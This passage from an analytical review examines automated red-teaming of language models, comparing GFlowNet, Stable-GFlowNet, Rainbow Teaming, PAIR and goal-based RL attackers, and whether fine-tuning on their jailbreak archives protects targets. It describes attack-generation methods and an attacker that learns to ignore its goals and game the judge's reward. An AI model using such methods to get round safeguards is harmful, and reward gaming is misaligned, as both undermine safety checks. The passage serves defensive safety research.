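Kwon and colleagues trace much of the instability of GFlowNet training to the estimate of Z. Suppose the attacker already writes A and B in the right proportion, but the estimate of Z is ten times too small. The expression in brackets is then −2.3 for both, so training raises the probability of whichever prompt the attacker has just written. These updates cancel out over many fresh samples but not in a small batch, so the attacker can drift towards a few prompts that happened to come up.

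Their solution is to compare prompts in pairs:

[log (π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log (R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

Z cancels out because it would appear in both halves of the comparison. If the attacker writes A and B at 90 to 10, the ratio of probabilities is 9 but the ratio of rewards is 1.5, so the loss is positive. At 60 to 40, the ratios match and the loss is zero. Kwon and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss has the same best distribution as trajectory balance if every prompt has some reward and some chance of being written.

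The noise filter keeps the attacker from learning from small differences in reward, which can arise by chance. The target's answers vary from one try to the next, so the same prompt might score 0.6 now and 0.7 later. The filter ignores any pair of prompts whose log rewards differ by no more than a threshold, which Kwon and colleagues set at 0.5. The log rewards of A and B differ by 0.41, so the attacker would never learn from comparing them directly. It can still learn the right proportion by comparing each of them with a third prompt that scores, say, 0.1. The filter therefore doesn't change the best distribution as long as a chain of comparisons above the threshold links all prompts.

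The fluency filter replaces the factor π_ref(x) in the reward. Weighting by naturalness lowers the reward for long prompts and rare words such as proper names, and it keeps the attacker close to its starting point. Kwon and colleagues look only at the seven least likely tokens in a prompt. If their average log-probability falls below a threshold, the prompt gets no reward. Otherwise, naturalness doesn't affect the reward.

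They tested four ways of handling fluency with each loss and counted the groups of similar successful attacks, without the noise filter:

| Treatment of fluency | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by naturalness | 14 | 20 |
| Cut-off on the whole prompt's log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Cut-off on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

How fluency is handled matters more than the choice of loss. Without a fluency constraint, both versions ended up writing gibberish that the judge scored as mildly harmful. Replacing the multiplication with a simple fluency cut-off raised the count at least fourfold, or nearly fourfold for the pairwise loss, in each column of Kwon and colleagues' results for the GFlowNet variants.

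Kwon and colleagues also removed Z without the pairwise loss, by replacing log Z with the mean or median of the batch. They counted 106 groups with the mean and 110 with the median, about the same as the 108 with pairs. Pairs are useful mainly because the noise filter needs them, and adding that filter raised the count to 121.

In the main comparison, the attacker and target were both Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Stable-GFlowNet had an attack success rate of 93% and the ordinary GFlowNet 94%, but Stable-GFlowNet's successes fell into 134 groups, compared with only 18 for the ordinary GFlowNet. Rainbow Teaming reached 33 groups, with a success rate of 66%. Kwon and colleagues list the trajectory-balance loss and the store of past prompts as parts of the ordinary GFlowNet, but not the second stage that helped Lee and colleagues so much. If they left it out, that may explain part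 of the gap between the two GFlowNets.

Stable-GFlowNet's lead was smaller on a model it had not trained against. On gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, its prompts produced 90 groups of successful attacks, with a standard deviation of 24 over three runs. A language model that was shown example attacks and wrote more of them produced 78 groups.

### Generated goals and repeated attempts

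Researchers can also make attacks more varied by telling the attacker what to ask for. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe such a method from OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first invents thousands of specific goals or extracts them from older attacks that people wrote. For each goal it also writes a criterion, such as whether the target's answer explains how to launder money. A judge model then turns the criterion into a yes-or-no question about that answer.

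The attacker makes five attempts at each goal in training and ten in testing, and sees its earlier attempts each time. From the second attempt on, part of its reward is one minus the attempt's similarity to the closest earlier one. Before comparing attempts, Beutel and colleagues strip the embeddings of the directions in which the goals differ, so the similarity mostly reflects style. Two requests for a satirical newspaper column then count as near repeats even if they concern different harms.

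The reward is the product of its parts, as in Wang and colleagues' QDRT, so a prompt that fails gets a low reward however new it is. Another factor penalises length, because the attacker had learnt to make its prompts look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. In the test on unsafe answers, OpenAI's moderation classifier decided what counted as a success:

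| Method | ASR | Diversity of prompts | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Goals, repeated attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's attack success rate (ASR) was 17 points lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but its attacks were far more varied. Results differed a lot between runs, most of all for curiosity rewards, where the ASR of 69% had a spread of 42 points over three runs.

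However, the attackers mostly ignored their goals. Judged by each goal's criterion, the success rate was 15% for the single-attempt version and only 3% for the repeated attempts. The reward averaged that criterion with the moderation score, and the attackers learnt that any flagged answer would earn reward. A long list of goals therefore doesn't guarantee that the attacks cover them.

This problem did not arise with prompt injections, where the goal's criterion was the only measure of success. With the full method, 35% of injections succeeded, compared with 2% for prompting without training. Because each goal has its own test, the method can also reward injections that are not toxic, such as ones that get the target to insert a link. The attackers were trained on injections in web pages and tested on injections in the output of software tools.

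Two methods from 2025 vary the target. Guo and colleagues trained Jailbreak-R1, an attacker with 8 billion parameters, to work against many models. Kwon and colleagues included it in their comparison without retraining it for their target. Only 7% of its prompts succeeded, but nearly all the successes were different attacks, and they fell into 75 groups. Active Attacks, by Yun and colleagues, fine-tunes the target between rounds of GFlowNet training so that old attacks stop earning rewards.

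### What limits the search when there is no grid

A language model used as an attacker gives every possible string of text some probability, so in principle its search space is unlimited. In practice it can learn only from the prompts it generates, and these depend largely on its starting data. Lee and colleagues start with a small GPT-2 model and fine-tune it on 3,003 harmful requests from two public datasets. Hong and colleagues prompt theirs with lists of ordinary instructions and limit it to 20 new tokens, too few for an elaborate pretext. Perez and colleagues penalise any output without a question mark. They also warn that the attacker inherits the biases of its training text, so it will write about some topics and groups of people far more than others.

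The fluency constraint removes other kinds of attack. Lee and colleagues exclude prompts with a total log-probability below −100 from the second stage, so a prompt whose tokens average −3 can be at most 33 tokens long. Ciphers and optimised strings of characters reach the cut-off at much shorter lengths. The filter in Stable-GFlowNet tolerates longer prompts, but seven scrambled tokens may be enough to cancel the reward. The runs that ended in gibberish show that dropping the constraint isn't a solution.

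The judge also limits the search, because an attack it doesn't classify as harmful earns no reward. It can also reward attacks that don't work. When Lee and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with a hate-speech classifier in training against Llama 2-chat, the attacker learnt to write requests for ways to hurt invented groups of people. The target refused, but the classifier still scored these exchanges around 0.9, while Llama Guard scored them 0.02 or less. Fine-tuning on such an archive would train the target on requests it already refuses.

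Format matters here as much as it does for Rainbow Teaming. Apart from the prompt injections, these attacks are all single messages. Beutel and colleagues use repeated attempts, but each is a separate try at the same goal, not a turn in a conversation with the target.

A trained attacker may well discover a style that no one would have put in a grid. But gaps are easier to see in a grid, because researchers can look for empty cells and read the list of styles. To find what a trained attacker has missed, they have to classify its prompts afterwards or test the target with attacks from another source.

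## What did fine-tuning on a Rainbow Teaming archive change?

Samvelyan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse attacks from their archives that had worked on it. The tuned model refused nearly every prompt in the held-out archives. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming from the beginning on the tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

### The experiment

Fifteen runs of Rainbow Teaming against the untuned model each produced an archive of 100 prompts. Twelve archives (1,200 prompts) were used for training and the other three (300 prompts) for testing. Every archive has the same 100 cells, one for each combination of risk category and attack style, so the training data contained 12 prompts for each combination.

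Llama 2-chat 70B, a larger model from the same family, wrote the refusals under a handcrafted system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message). It probably needed this prompt, because without one Rainbow Teaming succeeded against it at least 90% of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned the 7B model on only the pairs of prompts and refusals. They used batches of 32 pairs, so one pass through the data makes about 38 updates to the model's weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was very low at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

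| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the 300 test prompts, graded by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| ASR on the 300 test prompts, graded by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| ASR of a new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| ASR of PAIR, a different attack method | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
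| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

In counts, 0.3% is one successful prompt out of 300, and 0.7% is two.

The two benchmark scores each fell by less than a percentage point, so the model kept nearly all of the ability they measure. The reward models, which are separate models trained to predict how people would rate an answer, scored the target's replies to two public collections of prompts, one of harmful requests and one of ordinary ones. The safety score rose slightly, even though Meta had already used the harmful requests to train Llama 2-chat. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the small drop in helpfulness to training only on attacks, and expect that adding ordinary helpful examples would prevent it. None of these measures tests whether the model now refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

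The experiment also can't show whether the variety of the archives mattered, because it didn't include a model trained on the same number of less varied attacks. The unfiltered version of the search, which produced more repetitive archives, would have been a natural source of those attacks. Training on 1,200 repetitive attacks might have protected the model just as well or hardly at all.

### Why one model gives both 0.3% and 39%

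The 0.3% comes from replaying the archived prompts, and the 39% comes from a new search against the fine-tuned model. Both tests give 92% before fine-tuning because the archived prompts were selected against the original model. After fine-tuning, those prompts are no longer tailored to the model, whereas the new search had 2,000 iterations to find prompts that are.

The two tests also measure different things. The replayed figure is the share of prompts on a fixed list that succeed. The re-optimised figure is the share of cells in which the best prompt found succeeds, after hundreds of candidates have been tried in each cell, so it can be high even when each candidate has a very low chance of success.

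A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. The search's 32,000 or more candidates average at least 320 per cell, or about 243 after the similarity filter. If each candidate had an independent 0.2% chance of success, about 39% of cells would have at least one success (1 − 0.998²⁴³ ≈ 0.39). By the same calculation, the untuned model's 92% corresponds to about a 1% chance per candidate.

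On these assumptions, fine-tuning made successful prompts about five times rarer, whereas successes on the replayed test fell about 300-fold. The factor of five isn't an estimate of the real effect, because the search builds on its earlier successes and some cells are harder than others. It still shows that a tuned model can refuse almost every old attack while new ones remain fairly easy to find.

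Gaps in the grid can't explain the new successes, because the second search used the same categories and styles as the first, and the model had trained on 12 refusals for every cell. If the labels are accurate, the search found, for example, new role-play attacks about fraud that worked even though the model had already learnt to refuse 12 others.

This has two plausible explanations. The model may have learnt to recognise phrasing that the mutator often uses, in which case the search only had to find different phrasing. Or it may have learnt to refuse most harmful requests of each kind, but with enough exceptions for a long search to find some. The share of all candidates that succeeded in each search would help to decide between these, because it would show how rare successful prompts had become. The final archives can't show this, because they contain only the winning prompt from each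 cell.

The 39% also depends on the length of the search, which ran for 2,000 iterations. A longer search could find more successes. An attacker who ran fewer iterations would probably find fewer, so fine-tuning does make attacks take more searching to find, even where it doesn't prevent them.

Samvelyan and colleagues also attacked the untuned model with the original Llama 2 system prompt, which tells the model to be safe as well as helpful. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ASR was 51%, compared with 92% without a system prompt. By that measure, the prompt achieved much of what fine-tuning did. With Llama Guard as the judge, the ASR for the same prompt was 74%, so the size of the benefit depends on the judge. Meta had stopped recommending the prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

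### What the PAIR test can show

The only test with attacks from a method other than Rainbow Teaming used PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023. In PAIR, a language model writes an attack for one specific harmful request, reads the target's answer and revises the attack. On the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the attack success rate fell from 14% to zero after fine-tuning. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that their fine-tuning "also improves safety against out-of-distribution attacks".

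They don't say what the 14% is a percentage of. It probably comes from an earlier experiment in the same paper, where they ran PAIR against the untuned model with 20 attempts at each of 100 requests. Llama Guard classed 14 of the resulting 2,000 prompts as successful, and these covered 11 different requests. Dividing the 14 successful prompts by the 100 requests gives 14%. If they calculated it this way, the figure is neither the share of prompts that worked (0.7%) nor the share of requests that PAIR got answered (11%).

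They also don't say whether they ran PAIR again on the tuned model or replayed the old prompts, which affects how much a result of zero can show. With few tries, an attack that still works fairly often could fail every time by chance. The table gives the highest true success rate at which there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of every try failing.

| Possible meaning of the zero | Number of tries | Highest plausible true rate |
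|---|---|---|
| None of the 14 prompts that had worked still works | 14 | 19% |
| A new run of PAIR gets none of the 100 requests answered | 100 | 3% |
| None of 2,000 prompts works, whether old or new | 2,000 | 0.15% |

If they replayed only the 14 successful prompts, nearly a fifth of such prompts could still work. The 0.15% limit is much lower, but the rate before fine-tuning was already only 0.7% on that count. All three limits also assume independent attempts. PAIR's prompts were repetitive, with a self-BLEU of 0.74 compared with 0.51 for Rainbow Teaming on the same requests, so 2,000 of them provide less evidence than 2,000 unrelated prompts would.

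A more basic problem is that PAIR barely worked on the untuned model. JailbreakBench's classifier, which is stricter than Llama Guard here, counted only one success among the 2,000 prompts, so by that standard fine-tuning had almost nothing to improve. Even Llama Guard counted only 14, though the model answered each prompt four times and one harmful answer was enough for a success.

PAIR's prompts may also be more similar to the archive than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. The 14 successes come from a version of PAIR that used Rainbow Teaming's mutator model as the attacker, so the same language model probably wrote both the training and test attacks. Both methods also produce single messages in ordinary language.

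PAIR's styles also overlap with Rainbow Teaming's. When Wang and colleagues used PAIR to expand a training set for their own attackers, they sorted the resulting prompts with a list of styles adapted from Rainbow Teaming. The prompts covered seven of Rainbow Teaming's ten styles, including role play, slang and emotional manipulation. Their classifier had to choose from the list, so it couldn't identify new styles, and they used a different attacker and targets. Still, the result suggests PAIR often produces pretexts that a Rainbow Teaming archive already contains.

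The main difference is that Rainbow Teaming can select whichever fraud or cybercrime request succeeds most easily, while PAIR is given a fixed request. The test therefore provides some evidence that the model's refusals extend to requests that people chose in advance. It belongs in the middle row of the grid of held-out tests, which is for a different search that produces the same kind of prompt, but its column is unknown.

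Samvelyan and colleagues had stronger attacks available, including the 66 prompts, covering 41 requests, that had succeeded for Rainbow Teaming on JailbreakBench. If the tuned model had refused all 66, the highest plausible true success rate for such prompts would have been about 4%, compared with 19% for PAIR's 14 prompts.

They had also built archives of cybersecurity attacks against the same 7B model, organised by cyberattack tactic and prompt length. Human experts judged 94% of these attacks successful. Rerunning them after fine-tuning would have shown whether training on the general archive also protects against requests for technical help with hacking, which only one of that archive's ten risk categories covers. The paper reports neither test on the tuned model.

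The Rainbow Teaming paper's introduction describes the benefit as "improving resistance to unseen attacks and subsequent rounds of" Rainbow Teaming. The claim about subsequent rounds has good support, since the ASR of a new search fell by more than half. The claim about unseen attacks holds for new prompts from the same search, on which the model did extremely well. For attacks from other sources, the claim rests on a method that rarely succeeded even before fine-tuning. No test used attacks spread over several messages, ciphers or any other format outside the search space.

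### Later work and Llama 3

Few published experiments have repeated this fine-tuning. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), presents the same experiment with the same figures, so it isn't a second test. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on Rainbow Teaming attacks, but as part of a comparison between methods.

Other researchers have mainly used Rainbow Teaming as a baseline for their own attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could fine-tune models on the weaknesses QDRT finds, but their experiments measure only how well the attacks work. Dang and colleagues likewise compare RainbowPlus with Rainbow Teaming by how many prompts each finds and how successful and varied those prompts are.

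These comparisons show that another team might get a very different archive to train on. When Dang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming against Gemma-2-9B with a small mutator and one set of starting prompts, the ASR was only 2.84%. Wang and colleagues ran it against the same model and filled about two-thirds of a larger grid, with an average harm score of roughly 0.52 out of 1. The two measures differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Fine-tuning on an archive like the first would teach the model little, so a team with a weaker mutator shouldn't expect the protection achieved in the original experiment.

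The best-known practical use is at Meta, where several of Rainbow Teaming's developers worked. Samvelyan says the method has helped evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models. Meta's general approach to safety training differed from the original experiment in ways that could change the outcome. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta combined its safety data with all its helpfulness data, which Samvelyan and colleagues had proposed but not tried. It also collected "borderline" prompts, which resemble attacks, to help the models distinguish them from real attacks.

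Meta's 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B models to reach similar safety, and were harder to make safe without also making them refuse too much. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model, close to the size at which Meta found this balance difficult, and used neither borderline prompts nor helpful examples.

We can't tell from the finished Llama 3 models how much Rainbow Teaming contributed, because Meta trained them on many kinds of data at once. Rainbow Teaming worked as well against Llama 3-Instruct 8B as it had against Llama 2-chat 7B before fine-tuning. Even prompts found against the older model had an ASR of 57% on Llama 3 with four tries each, though the fine-tuned Llama 2 model had refused almost all prompts of this kind. Either Meta hadn't trained that version of Llama 3 on such archives, or the protection was much weaker when the attacks were only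 a small part of the training data.

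## Does training on one method's attacks protect against another's?

PAIR was a weak test of the model that Samvelyan et al. fine-tuned, because its attacks rarely succeeded even before fine-tuning. Lee et al. and Kwon et al. tested fine-tuned models against more methods, some of which succeeded over 90% of the time on the untuned target. In both experiments, a model trained on attacks from the group's own method resisted every other method, while models trained on other methods' attacks resisted the group's method much less. Both groups credit the variety of their attacks. One well-matched comparison supports this explanation, but the number of distinct attacks does not predict protection across different kinds of attacker.

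### The cross-attack design

In a cross-attack test, researchers run several attack methods against one target model and collect the prompts each method produces. They fine-tune a separate copy of the target to refuse each method's prompts, then test every copy on every method's prompts. Six methods therefore give six copies and 36 attack success rates (ASRs).

Suppose methods A and B both succeed 80% of the time on the untuned target. Tuning on B's attacks lowers A's success rate to 5%, but tuning on A's attacks lowers B's only to 60%. B's attacks then seem to cover most of what A can do, while A's cover little of what B can do. This reasoning works only if both methods were effective on the untuned target.

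These are replayed tests, because the attackers learnt to attack the untuned target and don't adapt to the tuned copies. When a copy is tested against the method that produced its training attacks, the test belongs in the top row of the grid of held-out tests. If the researchers reuse the training prompts, though, the test isn't held out.

### Weak rivals on Gemma-2b-it

Lee and colleagues attacked Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and collected 1,024 prompts from each of six methods:

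- **Imitation:** an attacker fine-tuned to imitate 3,003 public harmful requests.
- **Examples:** a language model that reads five public harmful requests and writes another.
- **REINFORCE:** a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm with no reward for novelty.
- **Curiosity rewards:** the method of Hong and colleagues, which uses another reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO.
- **One-stage GFlowNet:** the first stage of Lee and colleagues' own method.
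- **Two-stage GFlowNet:** their full method, with both stages.

Lee and colleagues instructed the target to write a refusal to each prompt. They then fine-tuned each copy with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama Guard classified the answers.

| Method | ASR on the untuned target | ASR on the copy tuned on two-stage attacks | ASR of two-stage attacks on the copy tuned on this method |
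|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3.9% | 0.02% | 92% |
| Examples | 18% | 1.7% | 83% |
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 81% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| One-stage GFlowNet | 12% | 0.7% | 88% |
| Two-stage GFlowNet | 85% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The copy tuned on two-stage attacks kept every method's success rate below 4%. The two-stage attacks worked about as well on the other five copies as on the untuned target.

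But several of the rival methods were too weak to test the protection. The attacker with curiosity rewards had no successes before the fine-tuning, so its failure afterwards isn't evidence of protection. REINFORCE's success rate fell from 98% to zero on all six copies, including those that resisted almost no other attacks. Its prompts were nearly identical, so the test amounts to trying one attack 1,024 times, and apparently even a slight change to Gemma's weights was enough to make that attack fail.

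The remaining drops are more informative. The attack success rate of the "examples" method fell from 18% to 1.7%, and that of the one-stage GFlowNet from 12% to 0.7%, while most other tuned copies of the model barely changed either rate. But the one-stage GFlowNet is hardly a separate method, because the two-stage attacker learned by imitating its best prompts. Lee and colleagues claim that their tuned model resists other attackers trained by reinforcement learning, but without REINFORCE and the curiosity method, the only such attacker left is the first stage of their own method.

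The failure of the other copies is also hard to interpret, because some of them barely learnt to refuse the attacks they were trained on. One-stage GFlowNet attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time on the untuned target and 11.1% of the time on the copy tuned on them. This is probably because the target already refused most of those prompts, so training it to refuse them changed little. Judging by the success rates, about 118 prompts in the one-stage set worked, compared with about 872 in the two-stage set, about 187 in the "examples" set and none in the curiosity set. The REINFORCE set had about 1,008 that worked, but they were nearly all the same.

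The two-stage copy was therefore the only one trained on hundreds of different prompts that worked. Training on the imitation and "examples" prompts, which Lee and colleagues describe as diverse but ineffective, did not help much.

Some of the published figures are doubtful too. For the copy tuned on curiosity attacks, three attack success rates match those of the untuned target to two decimal places, and one of the three seems to be in the wrong column, so these may be the untuned target's results. The paper also gives two different success rates against the untuned target for imitation (3.9% and 15%) and for "examples" (18% and 27%).

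Yun and colleagues later used the same design with an attacker about twelve times larger, and training it with curiosity rewards did produce successful attacks. On Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, these attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time before fine-tuning and less than 1% of the time after fine-tuning on two-stage GFlowNet attacks. On Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-3-4B, they still succeeded about a third of the time after the same kind of fine-tuning. The spread for these two models was 45 to 47 points over three runs, about what one run near 100% and two near zero would produce. So in one run on each model, fine-tuning seems to have blocked almost none of the curiosity attacks, even though the GFlowNet attacks used for training were more varied.

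### Four tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B

Kwon and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with nine methods and fine-tuned copies of the model on attacks from four of them: Rainbow Teaming, Jailbreak-R1, an ordinary GFlowNet and their own Stable-GFlowNet. Each method supplied 1,024 test prompts, and a prompt counted as successful if Llama Guard 3's average score over five answers was above 0.5. The results are averages over three trials.

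They added two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and SafetyDataset, to every copy's training data. For methods with few successful attacks, they repeated prompts until the set had about 900, which suggests they trained only on successful attacks. It isn't clear what refusals the copies learnt, because the main text describes one stock sentence but, according to the appendix, a Gemma 3 model wrote the refusals.

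The table gives the ASR of seven of the nine methods. The other two succeeded less than 1% of the time even on the untuned target.

| Attack | Untuned target | Tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Tuned on Jailbreak-R1 | Tuned on GFlowNet | Tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 2.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| PPO | 92% | 0.03% | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| PPO with curiosity rewards | 37% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0% |
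| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 64% | 20% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 83% | 56% | 23% | 0.8% |

The copy tuned on Stable-GFlowNet attacks kept every method's success rate below 1%. The copy tuned on Rainbow Teaming attacks blocked nearly all the PPO attacks but protected much less against the two GFlowNet methods. GFlowNet's success rate against that copy was 64%, with a spread of 29 points over three trials, so the true average could be quite different.

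All of PPO's successful prompts fell into about three groups of similar attacks, so the drop from 92% to almost nothing shows only that about three ideas stopped working. When an attacker mostly repeats one idea, a copy that learns to refuse that idea will refuse nearly all the attacker's prompts, which makes the results all-or-nothing. Repetition may also explain GFlowNet's large spread, since its successes fell into only 18 groups.

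Stable-GFlowNet is a better test because its successful attacks fell into 134 groups. Of these groups, 110 remained when the model was tuned on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, 88 when it was tuned on Jailbreak-R1's, and 43 when it was tuned on GFlowNet's.

### A doubtful starting point for Rainbow Teaming

By these figures, training on Rainbow Teaming attacks cut Rainbow Teaming's own attack success rate (ASR) from 66% to 1.8%. The 66% may be wrong. In a comparison of ways to group attacks, Kwon and colleagues list only 38 successful Rainbow Teaming prompts out of 1,024 (3.7%), while an ASR of 66% would mean about 677. Their counts for the other methods roughly match the published ASRs.

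Several other results fit an ASR of 3.7% better than one of 66%. The successes formed 33 groups, as expected from 38 prompts that are nearly all different. When Kwon and colleagues tried Rainbow Teaming prompts on two other models, between 3% and 4% succeeded, and these formed about 31 groups. With a different judge, ShieldGemma, the ASR on the original target was 2.3%, with about 20 groups. If the original ASR was 3.7%, changing the judge reduced successes and groups by similar proportions, but if it was 66%, successes fell by 97% and groups by only 41%. Kwon and colleagues also describe Rainbow Teaming as producing many distinct attacks relative to its success rate, which doesn't match an ASR of 66%.

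They accept the higher figure elsewhere and attribute the large drop under ShieldGemma to Rainbow Teaming spreading the same successful patterns across topics. But if 3.7% is correct, fine-tuning only halved the method's attack success rate.

That copy may have learnt from just 38 different attacks, each repeated about 24 times, far fewer than the 1,200 archived prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues used. Its weak protection against the GFlowNet methods could be due to a search that went badly, so the experiment isn't good evidence that quality-diversity archives in general protect less than GFlowNet attacks.

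### Does counted variety predict protection?

If more varied training attacks gave better protection, the copy tuned on GFlowNet attacks should have done worst against Stable-GFlowNet. It did best among the three copies tuned on other methods:

| Training attacks | Groups of successful attacks | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | Average cosine distance | Risk categories | ASR of Stable-GFlowNet afterwards |
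|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 18 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 4 | 23% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 5 | 83% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 7 | 56% |

GFlowNet's attacks were the least varied by every measure in the table, with almost complete word overlap. Yet the copy trained on them let through less than a third as many Stable-GFlowNet attacks as the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks. Three copies are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that these measures can't reliably rank training sets from different methods.

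Comparing the two GFlowNet methods gives the opposite result. Both used the same attacker model, public seed requests and judge. In one run they had almost the same number of successful prompts (962 for GFlowNet and 976 for Stable-GFlowNet), but Stable-GFlowNet's were far more varied. The copy tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts had a lower ASR against all nine methods than the copy tuned on GFlowNet's. Against GFlowNet's attacks, their ASRs were 0.03% and 4.7% respectively.

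Jailbreak-R1 provides the most useful test in this comparison because it is unrelated to either GFlowNet method. Its attacker is a larger model that writes long prompts with elaborate scenarios. Its ASR was 3.0% on the GFlowNet copy and 0.6% on the Stable-GFlowNet copy, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.4 points. The most obvious explanation for this fivefold difference is the greater variety of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, but their length may also have helped. Kwon and colleagues describe GFlowNet's prompts as short and simple and Stable-GFlowNet's as longer and more complex, which makes the latter closer in length to Jailbreak-R1's.

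Variety seems to help when the attacker and the number of successful prompts stay about the same, but other differences between methods can outweigh its effect.

### Other explanations for the protection

GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet are closely related methods, and both produce many direct instructions that begin with verbs such as "compose" or "create". A copy of the model trained on one method's prompts could therefore learn to recognise the other's phrasing. Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1 produce prompts in other ways, so their phrasing is likely to differ more.

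This would explain why the GFlowNet copy blocked most Stable-GFlowNet attacks despite its repetitive training data, but not why the Stable-GFlowNet copy also cut Jailbreak-R1's ASR by more than 90%. Similarity between attackers is probably part of the answer, but Kwon and colleagues did not measure it. They could have measured how close each test prompt was to the nearest training prompt and checked whether the copies still refused the most distant test prompts.

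Some methods may protect better because they supply more successful prompts for training. In the one run for which Kwon and colleagues give counts, Stable-GFlowNet had 976 successful prompts, GFlowNet 962, Jailbreak-R1 79 and Rainbow Teaming 38. The model copies trained on these prompts rank in the same order by resistance to Stable-GFlowNet's attacks. But if Rainbow Teaming had 677 successes, then under this explanation it should have protected better than Jailbreak-R1, and it didn't.

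Repeating the smaller sets up to 900 prompts gave each copy a similar amount of training but no new attacks. Still, the 962 prompts in 18 groups contain far fewer than 962 distinct ideas, so the count may matter mainly because it reflects how well each search worked.

Results from Yun and colleagues also suggest that successful prompts can protect a model even if they are repetitive. They trained copies of four models on 1,024 prompts from each method and then attacked them with the two-stage GFlowNet. They report defence rates, which the table converts to ASRs:

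| Copy tuned on prompts from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| No method (untuned) | 91% | 97% |
| Examples | 79% | 81% |
| Imitation | 51% | 74% |
| Curiosity rewards | 20% | 39% |
| REINFORCE | 12% | 37% |
| GFlowNet | 0.2% | 2% |

REINFORCE's prompts were nearly identical, yet training on them reduced the success rate of GFlowNet attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 91% to 12%. Across the four models, they protected about as well as the curiosity prompts and much better than the imitation and "examples" prompts, which almost always failed as attacks on the untuned models. The fine-tuned copy presumably learnt to refuse a wider class of requests, because it could not have learnt to refuse varied GFlowNet attacks by memorising one phrase. That class may include harmless requests.

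Lee and colleagues found that the same training had almost no effect on Gemma-2b-it, with 81% of two-stage attacks still working on the REINFORCE copy. The target and the attacker both differed, and the single prompt repeated against Gemma may have exploited a quirk of the model that had little to do with harmful requests in general. The protection from a repetitive training set may therefore depend on which prompt the attacker happened to repeat.

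The trained attackers start by imitating public harmful requests, and Kwon and colleagues also train every copy of the model to refuse those requests. If they used the same 3,003 requests as Lee and colleagues, and about 900 prompts from a single attack method for each copy, only about 23% of each copy's training prompts came from the method it is named after.

Yun and colleagues came closest to testing seed data alone when they trained on imitation prompts. This lowered the GFlowNet ASR on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 91% to 51%, although the spread over three runs was 36 points. Part of the protection in every copy that Kwon and colleagues trained may therefore come from the seed requests. That could explain why all four copies resisted PPO almost completely, but not why they differed so much against Stable-GFlowNet, since all four were trained on the same seeds. A fifth copy trained only on the seed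 requests would have shown how much each method added.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The cleanest test of whether variety itself helps would draw every training set from a single method. Stable-GFlowNet's 976 successful prompts fell into 107 groups in one run, so researchers could train one copy of a model on 100 prompts from 100 groups and another on 100 prompts from only ten. Both sets would share an attacker, seed data and target, but researchers would still need to keep prompt lengths similar and use the same refusals and number of training steps. If the first copy resisted other methods' attacks better, variety would be the likely reason.

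Comparing whole methods requires a different approach, because finding more successful attacks in the same time is a real advantage. Researchers could give each method the same number of queries to the target and report two results, one using all the successful prompts it found and one using the same number of distinct successful prompts from each method. Yun and colleagues equalise the number of scored prompts for the attackers they train by reinforcement learning, but not the number of successes among the 1,024 prompts that each method supplies for fine-tuning.

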